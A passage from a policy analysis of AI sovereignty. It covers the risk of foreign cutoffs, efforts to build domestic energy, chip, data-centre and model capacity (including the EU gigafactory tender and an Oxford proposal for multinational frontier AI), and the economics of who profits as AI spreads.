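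A promise from the US government itself would be more reliable, but American courts generally don't make the government pay damages when a general measure, taken for public reasons, stops it from keeping a contract. A law requiring notice and a hearing before the government could cut off an ally would constrain officials much more, but Congress would have to pass it and could later repeal it. Presidents also tend to want exceptions for emergencies.

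A contract can't bind the US government, but it can make a cutoff slower and more expensive. It could require the seller to refund the customer, help it move to another supplier, and keep spare parts in the country. That is enough for most businesses, but a power grid or a defence ministry needs a backup that works on the day the cutoff is ordered, such as a copy of the model's weights stored on local machines and sealed until the service stops. Developers would be reluctant to agree to this for their best models, because a government that had broken the seal could keep the weights permanently.

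## Building a domestic supply chain, from energy to applications

A sealed copy of a model's weights is useless without chips to run it, a building to house the chips, and electricity. A government that takes the risk of a cutoff seriously therefore soon asks how much of the AI stack it could supply at home. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said on 30 November 2026 that relying on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*.

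Supporters of building at home also hope to keep some of the jobs and profits that now go to foreign suppliers. A local developer can train a model on languages that American and Chinese companies neglect, and follow local copyright and privacy law from the start. Chatham House, a London think tank, says that AI companies are growing closer to their own countries' armed forces, which makes foreign customers more nervous about depending on them.

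At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told every country to treat AI as infrastructure, like roads or electricity, and to build its own from local language and culture. Nvidia's *'Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History'* reports that he also promised work for plumbers, electricians and steelworkers. Nvidia would sell the chips for nearly all of these projects. The projects do create construction jobs, but most end when a data center opens, because it needs few people to run it.

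### Energy

Self-sufficiency is most realistic in energy, since many countries already generate most of their own electricity. But power in the European Union can cost two or three times what it does in the United States and China, according to a European Commission report described in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026).

Electricity prices have a fairly small effect on the yearly cost of a very large AI data centre, which the EU calls a "gigafactory". Italy hopes to host one that would draw more than 120 megawatts, according to Key4biz's *Gigafactory AI, più che le città si candidano le partecipate di Stato*. Running at 120 megawatts all year, it would use about 1.05 terawatt-hours. That would cost €53 million at an assumed price of €50 per megawatt-hour, and €158 million at triple that price. The Commission expects such a site to cost at least €4–5 billion.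 If the equipment lasts five years, the owner also writes off around €900 million a year, so tripling the price of power raises the combined yearly cost by only about 11%.

Time is the bigger problem. A data centre can be built in a year or two, but new power lines and power stations often take much longer. France's newest nuclear reactor, Flamanville 3, started supplying the grid in December 2024, 17 years after construction began. A country that needs power sooner can burn gas instead, but three companies (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries) make most of the world's large gas turbines.

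France has done well at this layer because it built its nuclear reactors decades ago for other reasons. In 2024 it exported 89 terawatt-hours more electricity than it imported, enough for about 85 sites of the size Italy wants. President Macron used this surplus to attract investors, and at a Paris summit in February 2025 he announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, much of it from abroad. The United Arab Emirates pledged €30–50 billion for a campus of up to one gigawatt, and the Canadian investor Brookfield pledged €20 billion. Investors can stretch out or drop these pledges, and most of the computers will be imported. Still, France has attracted foreign offers to fund a layer that other countries struggle to finance.

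### Chips

Advanced chips are the hardest layer to bring home. TSMC makes 92% of them, and most of the rest come from South Korea, according to *The Great AI Game*, an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (Späth, 2026). TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, which makes almost all of the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Some of the materials are also a chokepoint, because China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths.

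A country that wants its own factory therefore has to buy Dutch machines containing American parts and learn to use them as well as TSMC does. Japan is trying to do this, and by April 2026 its government had put more than $16 billion into Rapidus, a company founded in 2022. Rapidus aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips, the most advanced kind, in the next fiscal year, which would be remarkably fast. It would then still need customers willing to move their designs from TSMC, and a factory running at low volume can lose money for years.

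China has the strongest motive of any country to replace foreign suppliers, and it has spent heavily to do so. Späth reports that former ASML engineers in Shenzhen have reverse-engineered the company's most advanced machine, but it was unclear in June 2026 whether their version fully worked. Since late 2025 China has also required chipmakers to use at least 50% domestic equipment when they expand. If China has got only this far, a country of ten million people has no prospect of building the whole supply chain itself.

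European companies have chosen a smaller goal. On 2 December 2026 eight of them, including Airbus, BMW and Siemens, proposed joint projects, among them a centre for designing advanced chips for cars, aircraft and robots. The centre would only design chips, and it aims to have its first designs in 2028, according to *BMW, Nokia și Airbus își unesc forțele* (2026). Good designs would give European companies products of their own and more bargaining power as customers. Another company would still have to manufacture the chips, most likely in Taiwan if they are very advanced.

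### Data centres

The EU's seven planned gigafactories are the largest public attempt at this layer outside the superpowers and the Gulf. The tender has two classes of site:

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| AI chips at each, at least | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for each, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money for each, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
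| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

The chip counts come from Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) and the sums from The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The EU would pay €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. National governments must at least match this, and private investors would provide another €20 billion, for a total of about €30 billion. Only the first €1 billion of EU money is firm, because the other €4 billion depends on a post-2027 budget that the EU has not yet adopted.

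The public money pays for computing time, not construction. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that private consortia must finance and build the sites, while the EU and national governments promise to buy part of the capacity once it exists. The EU's purchases at each site can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, so an equal national contribution would bring the public share to about a third. Paying only for finished capacity protects taxpayers if a site never opens, but it also means companies will build only if they believe they can sell the remaining two-thirds.

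Some companies seem unsure about bidding. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* reports that Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but is wary of the economics. Presse Augsburg's *Bericht* reports that Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos have pulled out of a planned German bid, and that the deadline for the large sites has been extended again. Bids were originally due on 12 November. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says that governments needed more time to approve their share of the funding for the medium sites. Winners have up to 18 months after signing to start operating, so most of the new capacity is unlikely to run before 2028.

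Even seven finished sites would leave Europe far from its goal. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, wants to raise Europe's share of world compute from under 5% to 15% by 2030, according to Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*. A group that includes the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager had proposed the same target in September. Because other countries are building too, Europe would have to much more than triple its compute to triple its share. If the world's compute doubled by 2030, Europe would need about six times what it has now, and if the total grew tenfold, about thirty times. Späth reports that the EU aims to at least triple its data-centre capacity over five to seven years.

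In November, von der Leyen estimated that Europe's AI ambitions need at least €500 billion of investment, according to Yeni Şafak's *AB'nin yapay zeka için en az 500 milyar avroya ihtiyacı var*. The gigafactory programme amounts to 6% of that. She said the shortage is worst in advanced models, chips and other hardware, as reported in Anews' *EU needs AI investments worth €500bn, von der Leyen says* (2026).

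### Models

The cost of training a frontier model is rising so fast that a budget can be out of date before a parliament approves it. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, projected the cost of the world's leading training run and leading compute cluster by extending past growth rates:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
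| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading compute cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

These figures may be underestimates. Abecassis and colleagues point out that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted training runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026. The figures also cover only a single run, whereas a frontier company conducts many experiments, some of which fail, before each release.

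The other chokepoint is skilled researchers. By some estimates that Späth cites, fewer than 1,000 people in the world can build and improve frontier models, and training such a researcher takes about ten years. American companies have offered the best of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which no university or ministry will match. Snabe's report counts 59 advanced models from the United States, 35 from China and two from Europe (including Britain).

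Switzerland completed a more modest project. In September 2025, two technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model in versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, and excluded websites whose owners had opted out. They also published the training data and methods, which hardly any company does, so another country can inspect how Apertus was made and rebuild it if necessary.

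But Apertus is far from the frontier. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), the larger version took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is a sixteenth of the threshold in the American rule of 2025 and the Chinese draft of 2026. The supercomputer that trained it uses thousands of Nvidia chips. So a small, rich country can make a lawful and useful model without any company's permission if it has already bought the chips and does not need the best model.

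### Applications

Applications are the cheapest and quickest layer to build, taking months where a chip factory takes years. A developer needs some programmers, knowledge of a particular trade and access to a model. The obstacles are more often domestic than foreign. Snabe, for example, wants faster certification of AI systems and shared databases of industrial data, with clear rules about who owns them. Von der Leyen says 37% of EU businesses use AI, so most have yet to adopt it.

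India has tried to help developers of AI models and applications by subsidising computing power. In March 2024 it approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. The mission contracted for more than 38,000 AI chips owned by private companies, which researchers and startups can rent for about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. It also chose local companies to build models that work in Indian languages. One of them, Sarvam, first adapted an open-weight model from France's Mistral, and in February 2026 presented models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch.

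The approach suits a country with many engineers and little spare capital. The agency that runs Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, agreed in 2025 to use Sarvam's technology for voice services in ten languages, run on the agency's own computers. An American cutoff would not stop such a service. Yet the mission's budget is about a quarter of the cost of one European gigafactory, and nearly all the chips are foreign. India has gained the ability to adapt and apply AI, which may well be more useful to it than being near the frontier, but it has hardly reduced its dependence on imported hardware.

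### Owning a data centre and controlling it

A data centre's owners receive the income from it, but others may be able to stop it working. France's largest planned AI campus, at Fouju near Paris, has an Emirati fund, a French state bank, Mistral and Nvidia as partners. The Emirati investors will take a share of the profits and could refuse to pay for an extension. They would struggle to do much else against the French government's wishes, because the buildings and staff are under French law. The US government owns none of the campus but can refuse export licences for the next generation of chips. Politicians therefore worry too much about foreign investment and too little about foreign equipment.

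A useful test of control is to ask what would still work a day, a year and five years after the supplier's government turned hostile. On the first day, a data centre full of Nvidia chips would keep running because the buyer owns the machines, but any foreign model it reached through an API would stop working. After a year, the data centre would have lost some machines to ordinary faults and would lack new versions of the software that runs them. If 5% of the chips failed each year, a site that began with 100,000 would have about 77,000 left after five years, all of them several generations old. It would then be poorly suited to training a frontier model, but it could still run a tax office's systems.

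A supplier's government can also influence a data centre without cutting off its supplies. The gigafactories are "open to a global user base", according to the tender. But under the November rule on rented compute, a site with 100,000 chips as good as Nvidia's B300 could rent only about 0.2% of them to Chinese customers before its supplies needed Washington's permission. American officials will therefore have a say in the site's list of customers, even if a European company owns the building and European taxpayers buy a third of its output.

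The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to make sure the gigafactories get their hardware. The letters should help if there is a long queue for chips, but they can't help if export law changes, because the companies have to obey their own government.

The EU can also lose control of a gigafactory through its customers. The tender lets large foreign cloud companies act as anchor customers, which rent a big share of a site early on and make it easier to finance. They may keep running their own services there, outside the gigafactory's sovereignty conditions. Open Future points out that the customers most able to fill these sites probably include the American companies whose dominance the programme is supposed to reduce. Bidders have to explain how they will find other customers over time, but if European demand is weak, the EU will have helped pay for more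 American cloud capacity on European soil. That capacity would still have some value because it would be within reach of European courts.

### Specialising in something others need

A country can protect itself by becoming indispensable instead of self-sufficient. If it makes one thing nobody else can make, its suppliers have a reason not to cut it off. Examples include ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan, and China's rare earth refineries.

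Some of these positions are stronger than others. ASML's machines contain critical American components, and Washington has threatened to withhold them to stop the Netherlands from licensing exports to China. The United States has in effect used the Dutch chokepoint for its own ends, against one of ASML's biggest markets. China doesn't depend on American parts to refine rare earths, so it was able to restrict rare earth exports in 2025 and win concessions. A country gains real leverage from an indispensable input only if it can make that input without help from the state it hopes to deter.

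Leverage of this kind also works slowly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting ASML machines, American AI companies would barely notice for months, because the existing machines would keep printing chips in Taiwan until they needed ASML's engineers to repair them. A hospital that had lost its AI service couldn't wait that long. Specialising also has its own dangers. Taiwan keeps TSMC's most advanced production on the island partly because the world's dependence on it helps deter a Chinese invasion. The customers who pay for TSMC's factories abroad want to reduce that dependence, and each new factory slightly weakens Taiwan's protection.

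Few countries can create a company like ASML, which took decades of research to build. More could aim to become one of several strong suppliers of power equipment, specialised chemicals or chip testing. That would give them something to trade in ordinary negotiations, though not a veto.

### Keeping a fallback that is good enough

A cheaper safeguard is to use the best foreign model every day and keep an open-weight one as a backup. Chatham House expects "good enough" technology to matter more if investors become less willing to fund frontier AI. It thinks smaller countries are better placed to compete in spreading AI through their economies and finding uses for it than in building the most advanced models.

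The seven gigafactories would hold at least 600,000 chips for about €30 billion, or roughly €50,000 per chip, including the building. One per cent of that budget, €300 million, would buy about 6,000 chips, enough to hold roughly 600 copies of a model as large as Kimi K3. Those copies could not serve a whole country, but they might keep its ministries, hospitals and power companies running.

Obtaining the chips is easier than keeping the fallback model ready for use. Each organisation has to test its software on that model and practise switching to it, or it will find out during the crisis that its applications don't work. Someone has to pay for machines that are idle much of the time, though universities could use them when they aren't needed. The fallback model will become outdated if foreign developers stop publishing weights. A team like the one that built Apertus could keep improving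 it, which is a better reason to fund such a team than the hope of overtaking OpenAI.

### Pooling, and the fight over who gets the building

Countries that can't afford a layer of the supply chain alone can share it. Eighteen EU members have agreed to jointly buy computing time at gigafactories. A consortium led by the Swedish telephone company Telia, with Nokia and others, plans a single gigafactory spread across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. It would draw on several sources of clean power and depend less on any one site.

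Governments that pool their money still compete to host the sites. Every bid needs the support of a national government, and Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain back bids for the three large sites, according to Observator News' *UE a lansat un program de 30 mld. €*. At least two of the five will miss out unless some of them join forces, as Italy and Greece have reportedly considered. Spreading seven sites around the continent makes political sense but is a poor way to train the biggest models, because chips in one place can exchange data faster than chips hundreds of kilometres apart.

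### The Oxford blueprint

The most ambitious plan for pooling is the blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025. Its 29 authors include a former science adviser to the Indian government and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. They argue that a group of middle powers, which they call "bridge powers", can build frontier models together and must do so to protect their sovereignty, economies and security.

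They argue that a country becomes dependent if it adopts American or Chinese models and weaker if it avoids them. They compare four ways out of this dilemma. Closed foreign models are good, but the supplier can cut off access. Open-weight models reduce the dependence but lag behind. A national champion gives partial control but is expensive, and every country that wants one has to pay the same costs again. They think only a partnership offers a competitive model and sovereignty at an affordable cost.

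The blueprint leaves its membership and budget open. It defines the candidates as countries with serious talent, data and compute that lack the scale to stay at the frontier alone. Its authors work mostly in Europe and Canada, with others from South Korea and India, which suggests the sort of group they have in mind. It projects costs for training runs and clusters but gives no total. The 2028 cluster, at $20.6 billion, would take about 60% of the EU's gigafactory money and put it in one place. Its cost is less than 0.1% of the combined annual output of the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Those countries could afford several times as much, but they would have to agree on it and keep paying as the bill doubled each year.

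**Compute.** In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in known clusters, against 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The blueprint relied on existing supercomputers such as Germany's Jupiter, with 24,000 chips, and on five gigafactories expected by 2027. There may now be seven, but they would open later than that. A site with 100,000 chips as good as Nvidia's B300, running together at 40% of their top speed, could do 10²⁶ operations in less than two weeks. That is more than any released Chinese model had used by late October 2026. One gigafactory would therefore have enough compute to train a very good model if its owners reserved it for that, but under the present plan they would rent it out to hundreds of customers.

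Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues hope to "call home" many of them with good pay, plenty of compute and a mission they can believe in. The count is generous, since it would include even a Canadian who has lived in California for twenty years. It helps identify candidates but gives little indication of how many would accept an offer. The blueprint also notes that Meta struggled to reach the frontier despite its money and chips, partly because it had too few leading researchers. A new public body would face the same problem with less money.

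**Governance.** The partnership would have a few core sites, fewer than it has members, so that researchers work side by side. Members could contribute money, chips, data or people, and receive rights in proportion. Governments would supervise, but appointed managers would make the daily decisions, since long searches for consensus have slowed other international projects. CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Airbus are the models. (The authors also list ITER, an international fusion reactor that is many years late, and accept that a project in AI would have to move much faster than its predecessors.)

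The most important governance question, which the blueprint leaves to the founders, is whether members would license the finished model, use it through a central operator, or publish it. If each member gets a copy of the weights, none can cut off the others. If the model stays in one country and the rest use an API, a South Korean ministry will have exchanged dependence on Washington for dependence on, say, Paris. According to the blueprint, partners with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold a model from the world. That is plausible, but the same differences would make it hard to agree on a release, or on what to do if a model turned out to be dangerous.

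**Feasibility.** Abecassis and colleagues propose that the partnership concentrate on a few research bets, especially on making AI reliable enough for hospitals and governments to trust. They do not claim it could match American spending, but they point out that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier for less money. Even if the project fell short, they say, members would still have better infrastructure, data and trained people.

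DeepSeek is an awkward example because Chinese developers have kept close to the leaders partly through distillation. A partnership of democracies could hardly base its independence on copying American models against their owners' wishes. The fallback benefits are more convincing, but a much smaller project, such as a larger version of Apertus, would also provide them, so they don't by themselves justify trying to build frontier models.

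### Is independence possible at all?

Späth, writing eight months later, concludes that virtually no state can plausibly control every layer of the stack, whatever it spends. In his view, the United States and China are competing for the lead, where coming second is a serious loss, while all other states are competing over the terms of their dependence. He thinks most of these other states waste effort by acting as if they were competing for the lead, and he advises them to decide which layers to secure and which to concede. A buyer can bargain where several suppliers compete, as in cloud computing, but has to accept the terms or go without where there is only one.

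The two works contradict each other less than it seems. Abecassis and colleagues don't propose that the partnership make everything itself, and they state in their notes that it would need American chips. They disagree with Späth about whether middle powers need their own frontier model. Späth thinks they don't, because open models have kept catching up within months and are good enough for logistics, targeting and most government work. Abecassis and colleagues expect the supply of open models to end, because governments will stop developers from publishing models that are dangerous enough to matter.

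China's draft controls, and the decisions by Meta and Alibaba to keep recent models to themselves, partly match the blueprint's prediction. Späth also concedes that the catching-up is a recent pattern that may not continue. But developers were still releasing strong open models in late 2026, and a country can download them today, while the partnership has no members or site.

If the partnership succeeded, its members would still be exposed to American export controls, but they would risk falling behind over several years as their chips aged, rather than losing their best model overnight. That would give them time to negotiate or find another supplier. This is a large improvement for an air force or a power grid, and it is the strongest argument for the blueprint, ahead of its hope of matching the leaders.

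The Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank, has warned governments against trying to do everything at home. One reason is that a government that puts €5 billion into a second-rate chip factory can't spend it on power lines, training engineers or helping hospitals use existing models. If Ding is right that countries gain most from using a technology widely, those investments would do more for national power than the factory. Requiring companies to buy a worse domestic model would be more harmful still, because every user would have to work with it every day to avoid a cutoff that might never come.

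That reasoning favours a small domestic fallback for the services that can't stop, and foreign technology for nearly everything else. It is weaker for a group of rich countries, which can share the fixed costs, than for one country alone. Europe's present €30 billion programme costs far more than a fallback would, but it spreads the chips over seven sites, sells most of the computing time to whoever will pay, and reserves no chips for a joint frontier model.

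## Who gains economically when AI spreads

A country that relies on foreign AI for most purposes is betting that it gains more from using the technology than it would from owning the companies that make it. When a hospital uses AI to read scans faster, the hospital and its patients get the full value of the time saved. The developer's profit is only what remains of the hospital's payment after the costs of chips, electricity and researchers. People who talk about "winning" the AI economy often conflate these two gains, though they can differ enormously in size and may go to different countries.

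### How little innovators usually keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created for society. Customers got most of the rest, largely through lower prices.

In Nordhaus's model, an innovator who finds a cheaper way to produce something can keep part of the saving, as profit above a normal return on capital, until rivals copy the innovation and competition pushes the price down. Nordhaus estimated these extra profits by comparing productivity growth with profits in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the value of their innovations at first, and that this share shrank by about 20% a year.

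The lifetime share is below 7% because the profits fade while the benefit to society continues. If people value a benefit 9% less for each year they wait for it, a permanent benefit of $1 a year is worth about $11 today (1 ÷ 0.09). The innovator's profits, which begin at 7 cents a year and shrink by 20% a year, are worth about 24 cents (0.07 ÷ (0.09 + 0.20)), or 2.2% of $11. If people are more patient and value a benefit only 4% less for each year they wait, the innovator's share falls to about 1.2%.

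This average for one country's whole economy hides large differences. The owner of a patented drug keeps far more than a firm that finds a better way to stack a warehouse. The method also attributes productivity growth to innovation when it may have other causes, such as better schooling, and it leaves out harms that prices don't reflect. The data end in 2001, before a few digital companies came to dominate search, phones and online shopping.

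AI developers may therefore keep more or less than 2%. Very few companies can train a frontier model, which should help them keep prices high. But rivals have been catching up within about half a year, so a model loses its advantage much faster than the typical innovation Nordhaus studied. Foreign buyers pay for the seller's costs as well as its profit, so even if the profit were tiny, the importing country would still be paying for chips and power abroad.

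### Why arrival is not enough

If buyers keep most of the value, poor countries should gain a great deal once a technology reaches them, but the historical record is less encouraging. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) examines 25 technologies invented over about two centuries, in up to 139 countries. It separates how long each technology took to arrive in a country from how intensively people there then used it. The two can be distinguished because, on a graph of use over time, late arrival shifts a country's curve to the right and light use shifts it down. The estimates account for richer countries buying more of everything.

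| Technology | Year of invention | Average delay before adoption | Average intensity of use (Western average = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

The delays fell almost everywhere, and faster outside the West, so poor countries caught up in how soon they got new technologies. But across all 25 technologies, non-Western countries used the newer ones less intensively, relative to the West, than the older ones. This relative use fell by about 0.5% for each year later a technology was invented. On that trend, it would be about 39% lower for a technology from 1950 than for one from 1850, though the table shows how much individual cases stray from the trend.

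A late start puts a country years behind, but it can still grow as fast as the leaders. Light use permanently reduces what a country gains from a technology, and if use gets lighter with each new technology, the country also grows more slowly. Suppose five technologies arrive one after another, each reaching every country at the same time and raising output by 20% where it is fully used. A rich country uses all five fully, and its output grows to 2.49 times the original level. A poor country gets 90% of the benefit of the first, then 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, and its output grows to only 1.92 times the original level. If the two had started with equal incomes, the rich country would now be 29% richer, entirely because the poor country used the technologies less.

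In 1820, average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. Comin and Mestieri put their estimates of when technologies arrived in each country and how heavily they were used into a model of economic growth. They found that differences in adoption account for about three-quarters of the increase. Later arrival outside the West explains much of the widening in the nineteenth century, and lighter use explains much of it in the twentieth. They don't try to explain why use diverged, and they dropped about a third of their country-technology pairs because the estimates were implausible or imprecise.

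With AI, the delay in a technology's arrival has nearly disappeared, since a new chatbot can reach most of the world on its release date. If the pattern holds, the income gap will depend on how much people use AI after it arrives. This fits Ding's theory that power comes from wide adoption, although Comin and Mestieri measured income, not power.

### Profit by layer

For now, most of the profit in AI goes to the companies that supply chips and run data centres, while the best-known model developers lose money.

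| Layer | Company | Quarter | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | August–October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $36.0 billion profit |
| Cloud | Amazon Web Services | July–September 2025 | $33.0 billion | $11.4 billion profit |
| Models | Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $17 billion | $0.6 billion loss |
| Models | OpenAI | July–September 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion loss (adjusted) |
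| Applications | Palantir | July–September 2025 | $1.2 billion | $0.4 billion profit |

The rows for chips, cloud and applications come from the companies' own accounts and are a year older than the others. Amazon's figures include ordinary computing and storage as well as AI, and Palantir is only one of many application companies. The table is therefore a better guide to where the money is going than to exact shares.

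The model figures come from Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, a Wall Street Journal report on what the companies told investors. OpenAI's revenue rose by about half from one quarter to the next, or a little over $3 billion, but its costs rose by about $4 billion, so its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The $7 billion gap between OpenAI's revenue and Anthropic's is unreliable because the two companies count sales differently, as Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* warns. Anthropic counts sales through partners in full, according to Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026).

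An operating loss means that investors are subsidising customers, though it doesn't prove that today's models are unprofitable to run, since it also includes the cost of developing future ones. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users. More than a billion other people get some value from it without paying, although OpenAI has begun to show advertisements. This fits the pattern Nordhaus described, at least while investors remain willing to fund the losses.

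An AI company's profits go to its shareholders, who may be based in other countries. Japan's SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX both own part of OpenAI, so a country can buy a share of future profits without training a model, though it can also lose the money. Owning shares doesn't give it the right to keep using the product if Washington orders a cutoff.

### What would move the profit

Profit goes to whichever layer of the AI industry customers find hardest to replace. In a hypothetical example, a law firm pays $100 for an AI research service. The application company pays $40 of this to a model developer, which pays a cloud company $25 for computing and has $15 left for research and profit. If several hosts then offer an equally good open-weight model for $28, the developer has to match that price, and its margin falls from $15 to $3. The application company keeps the $12 it saves, unless close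 rivals force it to lower its own price, in which case the law firm gets a cheaper service. The cloud company and its chip supplier lose nothing, and may sell more because lower prices attract more use.

Competition from Chinese open-weight models is already helping to lower AI prices. These models have taken a large share of use among developers who shop around, and OpenAI has cut its prices. PYMNTS reports that in October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for routine work such as invoice processing, at half the price of two others in its range. OpenAI was also trying to win Anthropic's business customers, so open weights are only part of the reason for the cuts.

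More competition among chipmakers would lower the cost of every model and reduce the largest profits in the table. A chip shortage would raise both. Developers could charge more if one of them moved years ahead of the rest, or if fewer companies published their weights. The second is a real possibility, since the open share of newly released notable models has been falling since 2020, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which calls this a closing window for developing countries.

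Government restrictions that remove sellers from a market, such as American controls on chips or Chinese controls on model weights, also tend to let the remaining sellers charge more. They can therefore raise profits in the country that imposes them while slowing adoption in countries that had no part in the dispute. The effect is smaller when more competition remains, so a foreign buyer barred from one of five similar models would pay almost the same as before.

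### Earning from the supply chain

Some countries earn a good deal from AI without making models. The World Bank reports that goods used to build AI systems, such as chips and electronics, grew from about 13% of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17% by the end of 2025. Low- and middle-income countries supplied about a third of these exports by value, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand.

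But export figures overstate what the exporting country earns. If a factory in Vietnam imports $90 of parts and exports a $100 component, Vietnam earns only $10. The most valuable work, such as chip design, needs large research budgets and rare skills, so it stays in a few countries. More than a fifth of the world's investment in new foreign projects in 2025 went to data centres, and Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia were among the ten largest recipients. Data centres bring in foreign currency but use a lot of power and water.

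Countries with little capital may gain more from building applications than from building models. The World Bank examined descriptions of about 3,600 AI start-ups in developing countries and found that 72% adapt existing technology for other businesses, while fewer than 1% work on foundational models or other advances in AI. These companies are customers of foreign developers, so they benefit directly when model prices fall. This is one reason cheap access can be worth more to a country than a share of the model industry.

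### Who is using AI

The broadest comparison of national use comes from Microsoft's AI diffusion reports, in which Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product. For April to June 2026, the share was 18.8% worldwide, 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% in Singapore and 13.4% in Thailand, according to อินโฟเควสท์'s *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026). The United States, where most of the leading models come from, ranked 21st with 33.0%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

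Microsoft says the gap between richer and poorer countries is widening. It compares the "Global North" with the "Global South", and earlier figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026):

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | South as a share of North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 57% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 57% |
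| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 56% |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 56% |

The gap in AI use between the North and the South has grown by almost three percentage points in a year, but the ratio has barely changed. If use grows at the same percentage rate everywhere, the gap in points widens until the leaders start to run out of new users. In the latest quarter, use grew by about 5.2% in the South and 4.7% in the North. Poorer countries are failing to catch up, which is a problem, but the figures don't yet show them falling further behind in relative terms.

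Microsoft attributes the gap to electricity, internet access and skills. By its figures, only 48.2% of people in the South have basic digital skills, compared with 70.1% in the North. Language also affects adoption. Japan and South Korea were among the countries where use grew fastest, which Microsoft attributes partly to models that work much better in Japanese and Korean. A foreign developer can evidently increase adoption a lot by improving its product in a country's language, though a local developer may have stronger reasons to try.

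Microsoft's measure is a poor guide to how much people use AI, because it counts anyone who visited one of 19 tools even once, according to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*. Microsoft bases its estimates on activity on its own platforms, then adjusts for other devices and internet access. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and that several sub-Saharan countries are given their regional average. The figure for China is the most uncertain. Microsoft put AI use there at 16.4% in early 2026, while the World Bank assumes that 53% of Chinese internet users use chatbots like ChatGPT. The two figures cover different populations, but that can't explain most of the difference.

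Anthropic's Economic Index covers only use of the company's Claude models, but in more detail. It samples conversations and records what people were trying to do. The January 2026 edition covered a million conversations and a million API records from one week in November 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*. The United States, India, Japan, Britain and South Korea had the most total use. India's high total owes a lot to its large population. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic found that Indians used Claude only 0.27 times as much as their share of the population would suggest, while people in Singapore used it 4.6 times as much as theirs would.

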